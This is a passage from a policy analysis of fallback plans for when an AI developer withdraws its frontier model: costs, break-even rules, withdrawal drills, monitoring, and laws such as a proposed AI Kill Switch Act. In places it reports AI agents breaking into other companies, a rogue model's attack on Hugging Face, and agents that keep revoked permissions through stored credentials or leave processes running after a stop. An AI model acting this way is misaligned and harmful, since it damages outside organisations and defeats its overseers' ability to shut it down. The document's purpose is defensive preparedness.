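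Monitoring costs much more, but it is a safeguard on the main model, and the company would pay for it even without a fallback. OpenAI estimates the compute cost of monitoring at roughly 20%, though the rate varies widely between workloads. At 20%, monitoring all the example company's agents would use about $44 million of computing a year at customer prices, three times the total in the table. OpenAI's actual bill is unknown. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI did not say what share of its computing it monitors, and that it will not pass the cost on to customers.

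### When a fallback pays for itself

A fallback pays for itself if its yearly cost is below the loss it avoids:

yearly cost < (withdrawals a year) × (days each) × (daily loss avoided)

The daily loss avoided should exclude any extra spending the fallback requires during a withdrawal, such as overtime.

Suppose the example company withdraws its frontier model twice a year for 18 working days each time. Its engineers lose 50% of their output without a fallback and 20% with one. The fallback therefore saves 30% of $1.5 million a day, or $450,000. Over 36 days that comes to $16.2 million, about 4% of payroll, so the full set in the table barely pays for itself.

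The result depends on how the company counts days. A withdrawal of 18 calendar days contains only about 13 working days, and counting only those reduces the avoided loss to $11.7 million, which makes the full set a poor investment. The frequency of withdrawals and the size of the loss matter even more.

| Withdrawals of 18 working days | Loss falls from 50% to 40% | Loss falls from 50% to 20% | Loss falls from 90% to 50% |
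|---|---|---|---|
| **One every five years** | $0.5 million | $1.6 million | $2.2 million |
| **One a year** | $2.7 million | $8.1 million | $10.8 million |
| **Two a year** | $5.4 million | $16.2 million | $21.6 million |
| **Four a year** | $10.8 million | $32.4 million | $43.2 million |

*Loss avoided per year by a company with 1,000 engineers at $1,500 a day.*

Anthropic and OpenAI averaged two withdrawals each in 2026, with one at Anthropic and three at OpenAI. But 2026 may have been an unusual year, and most of OpenAI's suspensions affected research runs more than engineers' daily tools. The right-hand column is close to what Anthropic's staff polls imply about losing all AI compared with going back one model, although they are weak evidence.

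The calculation also assumes that an unprepared company would have no substitute model until the withdrawal ended. It would probably improvise one, since a frontier developer usually still sells older models. If improvising took five working days, preparation would save only those five days, and two withdrawals a year would cost an unprepared company an extra $4.5 million. Even the basic set would then cost slightly more than it saved in engineers' time.

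Pay is an imperfect measure of what staff time is worth. Engineers presumably produce more value than they cost, and a late model release could cost far more than the idle time that caused it. But staff can finish some postponed work later, so part of the measured loss is only a delay.

Including outages strengthens the case for the basic set. A developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue earns about $5.7 million an hour. If practised runbooks shortened one outage a year by an hour, they could save about as much as the basic set costs, although subscribers usually keep paying through a short outage. Preventing one serious security breach could be worth even more. A company should therefore pay first for the people and runbooks that protect its critical functions, then use the break-even rule to decide whether to reserve capacity for ordinary engineering work.

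### Why companies may prepare too little

Competition discourages developers from keeping spare capacity. A rival that uses all its processors for new models can train and sell more of them, while a reserve brings no benefit until something goes wrong. Money is also tight. The Next Web reports that OpenAI does not expect to make a profit until at least 2030. Shortly before OpenAI slowed its training in August, Anthropic argued that its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety group, said that how long OpenAI's effort lasted would depend partly on market pressure.

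A developer's incentive to keep a fallback also depends on whether its rivals lose their models too. A fallback is valuable if only one developer has to withdraw its model, because its rivals get further ahead every day. Developers have less commercial reason to prepare for a government order that stops all of them at once, since none would fall behind the others.

Competition does not rule out spending on safeguards, since OpenAI accepted the cost of monitoring after seeing its agents break into other companies. Meta argues that reliability even helps it grow faster, because being able to recover from sudden failures lets it try new data centre designs. Meta gives no figures for this, but an AI developer could benefit similarly if it could test a new model internally and remove it within minutes.

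A fallback also makes a company readier to stop a model it doubts. Let *D* be the cost of the disruption if the company stops the model, *H* the harm if it keeps using a faulty one, and *p* the chance that the model is faulty. Stopping now costs *D*. Continuing costs *p*(*H* + *D*) on average, because the company will have to stop a faulty model eventually anyway. Stopping is cheaper when

*p* > *D*/(*H* + *D*)

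In the example, an 18-day withdrawal without a fallback costs $13.5 million. If a fault would cause $100 million in harm, the company should stop the model once it sees a 12% chance of a fault. With a fallback, the disruption costs $5.4 million, and the company should stop the model at about a 5% chance.

### Does a fallback encourage risk-taking?

A company that knows it can easily replace its main model may give that model wider permissions or release it to staff with less testing, just as drivers with better brakes may drive faster. If this effect were large enough, a good fallback could make serious incidents more common.

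However, a fallback lowers the cost of the disruption without reducing the harm a model does before anyone stops it. With the figures above, a faulty model costs the company $113.5 million without a fallback and $105.4 million with one. This 7% saving gives the company little reason to take more risk, while the fallback more than halves the level of suspicion at which it should stop the model.

The reply is weaker when outsiders bear most of the harm. Suppose the company counts only $10 million of the $100 million as its own loss. The fallback then cuts the cost of a faulty model, as the company sees it, by about a third. The company also waits too long to stop the model, until the chance of a fault reaches 57% without a fallback or 35% with one. The July attack on Hugging Face was such a case, because other companies bore much of the damage.

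A developer can limit the problem by deciding the main model's permissions as if it had no fallback. The people who approve a deployment would then have to show that the model is safe enough to use, and could not justify more risk on the grounds that the model is easy to replace.

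## How is a fallback tested, and does any rule require one?

A company can test a fallback by switching off its frontier model and trying to keep working without it. The safest approach has four steps, starting with a discussion and ending with an unannounced withdrawal across the company. No law in force appears to require such a test, or even a fallback. The laws and bills aimed at AI developers deal with stopping a model rather than operating without one.

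### Four tests

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers set escalation protocols and hold regular exercises. The paper addresses AI that escapes human control, so its exercises could end once staff had contained the AI. A withdrawal drill has to continue past that point to test whether the developer can keep operating without the model.

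The cheapest test is a tabletop exercise, in which the people who would handle a withdrawal talk through an invented one. Twelve people for half a day would cost about $9,000 at $1,500 per person per day. The facilitator might start with a government letter that arrives on a Friday evening, then add complications. Many could come from Carlucci and colleagues, who list about 250 ways in which control of a coding agent could fail, grouped into about 30 types. In one, the company cuts an agent's permissions but the agent keeps its old ones through a stored credential. In others, processes that the agent started keep running after it stops, or the stop interrupts an operation that has deleted the old data but not yet written the new. Some failures are human, such as each manager assuming that another has given the order.

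A tabletop exercise tests people's decisions but not the systems. Participants may all agree that a switch takes ten minutes when it takes two hours. The next test is therefore to move one team to the fallback model for a week. Engineers block the frontier model for that team in the middle of a working day, so that some tasks are half finished, as they would be in a real withdrawal. The best choice is a team that uses agents heavily but runs nothing critical.

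This test should also cover the monitors. Carlucci and colleagues note that when a company upgrades its model, the agents' behaviour changes overnight while the monitoring still fits the previous model. Moving to a fallback could cause the same mismatch. Staff can plant a few harmless violations during the week and count how many the monitors catch. They should repeat the test whenever either model changes.

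In the third test, people run one critical function with no language model for a full day, which is long enough to include a shift change and at least one routine release. Observers take notes but do not help. The person in charge ends the test if the function has been below its minimum service level for half the time it would take for harm to begin.

The last test is an unannounced withdrawal across the whole company. Before its 2021 outage, Facebook had practised losing a region but never the entire backbone, which is a good argument for testing at this scale. A few people know in advance, and one of them can call the test off. Customers keep their normal service, and the frontier model keeps monitoring agents in the background in case the fallback monitor misses something. For the example company with 1,000 engineers, a day at 20% below normal output costs about $300,000. If the fallback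 doesn't work and output halves, the day costs $750,000, which is a good reason to run the cheaper tests first.

| | Tabletop exercise | One team for a week | One function for a day | Whole company, unannounced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Time to switch** | Minutes until someone gives the order | From the block to the first finished task | From the block until people control the function | Until the last request to the model stops, and until each function recovers |
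| **Minimum service level** | Share of functions with a named substitute and owner | Share of the team's duties at their agreed level | Hours at or above the level | Share of functions at their level, every hour |
| **Errors** | Wrong or disputed steps | Faulty changes, compared with a normal week | Wrong or missed actions | Faults found that day and in the following month |
| **Backlog** | Work that participants expect to postpone | Unfinished tasks at the end of the week | Requests waiting, and time to clear them | The same, for each function |
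| **Hidden dependencies** | Suspected ones, to check later | Those in the team's tools | Those in the function | All of them, with any that blocked the shutdown listed separately |

*Author's proposal.*

### Interpreting the results

Averages can hide a serious failure. Suppose a company tests six functions for eight hours, and the login system fails for one hour and code deployment for three. The functions met their minimum service levels for 44 of 48 combined hours, or 92%. But the one hour without logins may have mattered more than the three without deployment. The company should also record whether each function recovered before its failure would have caused harm.

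A few successful drills are weak evidence that a fallback is reliable. A fallback that failed half the time would still have a one in 16 chance of passing four drills in a row. The faults a drill reveals are usually more useful than a pass.

Staff can also estimate how many hidden dependencies they have yet to find by having two teams search separately. Suppose one team finds 12 dependencies, the other finds 10, and six are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's list, so its 10 are probably about half of all the dependencies, which makes the total about 20. Together the teams have found 16, so about four remain. This works only if the teams search independently and all the dependencies are about equally easy to find.

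A one-day drill cannot show what three weeks would be like, because staff can work late and postpone maintenance for a day, and the backlog will still look small. The company can measure how fast the backlog grows and project that over the length of the 2026 suspensions, but the projection will leave out tiredness and equipment failures.

### When the lost model wrote the recovery plan

Practising for the loss of a frontier model is harder in one way than practising for the loss of a data centre, because the model may have written the runbook, the scripts that the runbook relies on, the diagram of which systems depend on which, and the tests that confirm a recovery. All of these can contain the same mistake. If the model misidentified the service that handles logins, the runbook will restart the wrong service, and the test will pass because it checks that same service.

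Carlucci and colleagues propose that safety criteria and monitoring tools be independent of the system they evaluate. If the system has influenced them, the company should set them aside until it can rebuild them from independent sources. In a drill, people should therefore decide beforehand what counts as success and check it themselves by logging in or sending a request. An engineer who has never seen the runbook can also inspect the live system and write down the steps they would take. Where those steps differ from the runbook, at least one of the two needs correcting. This could take a day or two per runbook, so it makes sense only for critical functions.

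The search for hidden dependencies has the same weakness. If both teams start from a diagram that the model drew, they will tend to find and miss the same dependencies. If nine of the dependencies in the earlier example were on both lists, the estimated total would fall to about 13. The teams would have found 13, so they would wrongly conclude that almost none remained.

A company should add examples from its own incidents to the list of complications for the tabletop exercise. Carlucci and colleagues generated their scenarios with a language model and used a second instance to group them, and they warn that this may have skewed which scenarios they considered.

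Some drills rehearse withdrawing a model because it has misbehaved. Internal coding agents can often read the documentation of their own safeguards, so the company should keep the date and pass criteria of these drills where no agent can find them.

### What developers have published

No frontier developer appears to have published the results of a drill in which it withdrew its own model. The nearest thing is a general statement of ability. Carlucci and colleagues use public documents to describe a generic developer that has some ability to pause or restrict a model, or to fall back to a weaker trusted model or a human-led process, if confidence in the main system drops far enough. The documents don't specify what information would prompt it to do so.

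Company safety frameworks add little. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) finds that those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI provide for delaying development or withholding a release, but not for interrupting a model that is already running. Microsoft's 2022 Responsible AI Standard goes further by requiring its development teams to describe a rollback plan and a way to turn features off, with the time each takes to reach every endpoint. That is close to the first measure in the table above, although Perez notes that the standard assumes these abilities exist and doesn't require anyone to build them.

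Guidelight, which publishes standards for AI control, reportedly gave OpenAI three points out of five for its containment plans in August 2026 and gave Anthropic and Meta none. It used only public evidence, so a zero may mean that a company has no plan or that it has kept its plan private. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions* (2025), for example, records one company that described emergency-response controls in a survey but had disclosed no formal plan.

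A company could get full marks for containment and still be unable to keep working, for example because nobody can merge a code change once the model is gone. A containment plan lists the access to cut, the credentials to revoke and the people who can order these steps, and it succeeds once the model has stopped. A continuity plan covers who does the model's work after that, with what tools and to what standard.

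### Rules about stopping a model

Of the bills, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) comes closest to requiring a fallback. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The text that Lieu posted would require large AI companies to maintain the ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut it down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these after a serious incident. The company would then have to preserve the model's weights and records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied.

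The bill does not itself require a fallback. When writing the detailed rules, the Secretary must consider a graduated set of measures, including moving operations that depend on the model to a backup system or an earlier version, but could decide against that measure.

An order could still force a developer to use its fallback for some time. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and failure to answer would count as a refusal. A company that objected immediately might work without the model for five days while it waited for an answer, and for longer if it went to court.

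The bill is less clear about which models and incidents it covers. It applies to companies that offer the technology to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it, but the text doesn't settle whether a model they use only internally would count. The bill also excludes incidents during red-teaming or other structured testing. Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026) presents the bill as a response to the attack on Hugging Face, but that attack began in a test, so a company in OpenAI's position might argue that the bill wouldn't allow an order in such a case.

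Under the posted text of the bill, most violations would carry a penalty of up to $2 million a day, and only breaches of the section on emergency orders would carry up to $20 million a day. Press accounts differ from this. The Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* gives a maximum of $20 million per violation. *OpenAI cyber incident fuels Capitol Hill action bipartisan House bill*, from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu and based partly on POLITICO's reporting, gives $20 million a day. According to Perez, the bill went to a House subcommittee on cybersecurity and had not become law by early October.

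European law also concentrates on stopping AI systems. Perez explains that the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or similar procedure that halts them "in a safe state", a term the Act does not define. The Act says such systems may achieve robustness through backup plans, but it does not require them, and a developer's internal coding agents would probably not count as high-risk. For general-purpose models, the European Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's voluntary code of practice commits companies to similar steps if they judge a model's risks unacceptable. Neither the Commission's powers nor the code covers how the company would operate afterwards.

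California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to assess catastrophic risks from their internal use of models and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act will require similar reporting from January 2027. Neither law gives anyone the power to interrupt a model or requires a developer to prepare for losing one.

Lawmakers have some reason to deal with stopping AI systems before they deal with fallbacks. Perez surveyed 40 AI laws, policies and other governance documents and found binding requirements to stop a system in only seven. He also examined 1,213 incidents of harm from AI and found that nothing had stopped the system in about 80% of them. Two language models did most of the classifying, and when Perez checked 24 cases on which they agreed, he overruled them in five. The incidents also come from a public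 database, so they show little about what happens inside AI developers.

### Two proposals that come closer

Perez proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities owe the people they serve a duty to sustain essential services when an AI system is interrupted. They would have to provide a defined minimum, such as enough to triage patients, authorise payments or keep water flowing, but not restore normal service. Separate rules for each sector would set the minimum. US rules for health data, the power grid and banks already require emergency or recovery plans, but Perez finds none that requires organisations to be able to deliver a service without AI.

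The duty would not fall on AI developers, but Perez wants the authority that supervises AI systems to have its own plan of this kind, because it might otherwise depend on a system it needs to shut down. The same reasoning applies to a developer, which must be able to investigate and contain its model without that model's help. Perez also recommends keeping offline copies of essential records that no agent can reach and testing whether staff can restore them. A developer could do both without waiting for a law.

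Carlucci and colleagues include a safety requirement that a company's systems must never create "technical or operational dependencies" that prevent a safe rollback or an emergency shutdown. Taken seriously, this requires a fallback for every critical function. If the company can revoke stolen credentials only through its frontier model, for example, shutting that model down is unsafe, and managers will hesitate to do it.

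Under a related requirement, if a drill reveals such a dependency, the model may not take any more actions that affect safety until the company has restored its ability to shut the model down. This is much stricter than adding the fault to a list of repairs, and it would give teams a strong reason to look for dependencies before a drill. Carlucci and colleagues derived these requirements by restating each hazard on a list as a condition to prevent it, so the requirements follow logically from wanting to avoid the hazards. Nobody has yet shown that a company can meet them at reasonable cost.

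### The case against a mandate

Publishing drill results could help attackers, who might learn, for example, which functions fail without the model or how many minutes staff take to respond to an alert. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge this danger in their proposals for disclosure, and suggest that companies publish only aggregate or redacted figures and show the full data to a designated auditor in confidence. The AI Kill Switch Act similarly exempts the non-public information in companies' submissions from freedom of information laws. The need for secrecy is therefore a good objection to public reporting but a weaker one to confidential inspection.

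Box-ticking is harder to prevent. If a rule requires only a plan, a company can comply by writing one, and Shelby's warning about fallbacks that exist only on paper would apply. Requiring drills is better, but companies would be tempted to choose easy ones, particularly if they could be fined for failing. An auditor could instead choose which function to test and when. The regulator could also borrow a provision from the AI Kill Switch Act, under which a technical defect is not a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. Staff would then have less reason to hide problems found in a drill.

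Companies also differ too much for one design to suit them all. A developer that already serves several older models can switch to one of those, while a newer company may have only one capable model and would have to rely on people or a rival. Even a rule about results, such as a minimum service level, could do harm if a developer kept a doubtful model running to meet it. Any such rule would have to let an emergency stop take priority.

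These objections are strongest against a duty to keep ordinary research going. If research stops, the developer bears most of the loss and can decide how much to spend on avoiding it. But outsiders bear much of the harm if nobody can monitor the remaining agents, revoke a credential or roll back a faulty release. It would be easier to justify a narrow duty to keep those functions working without the frontier model and to test them every year in front of an auditor.
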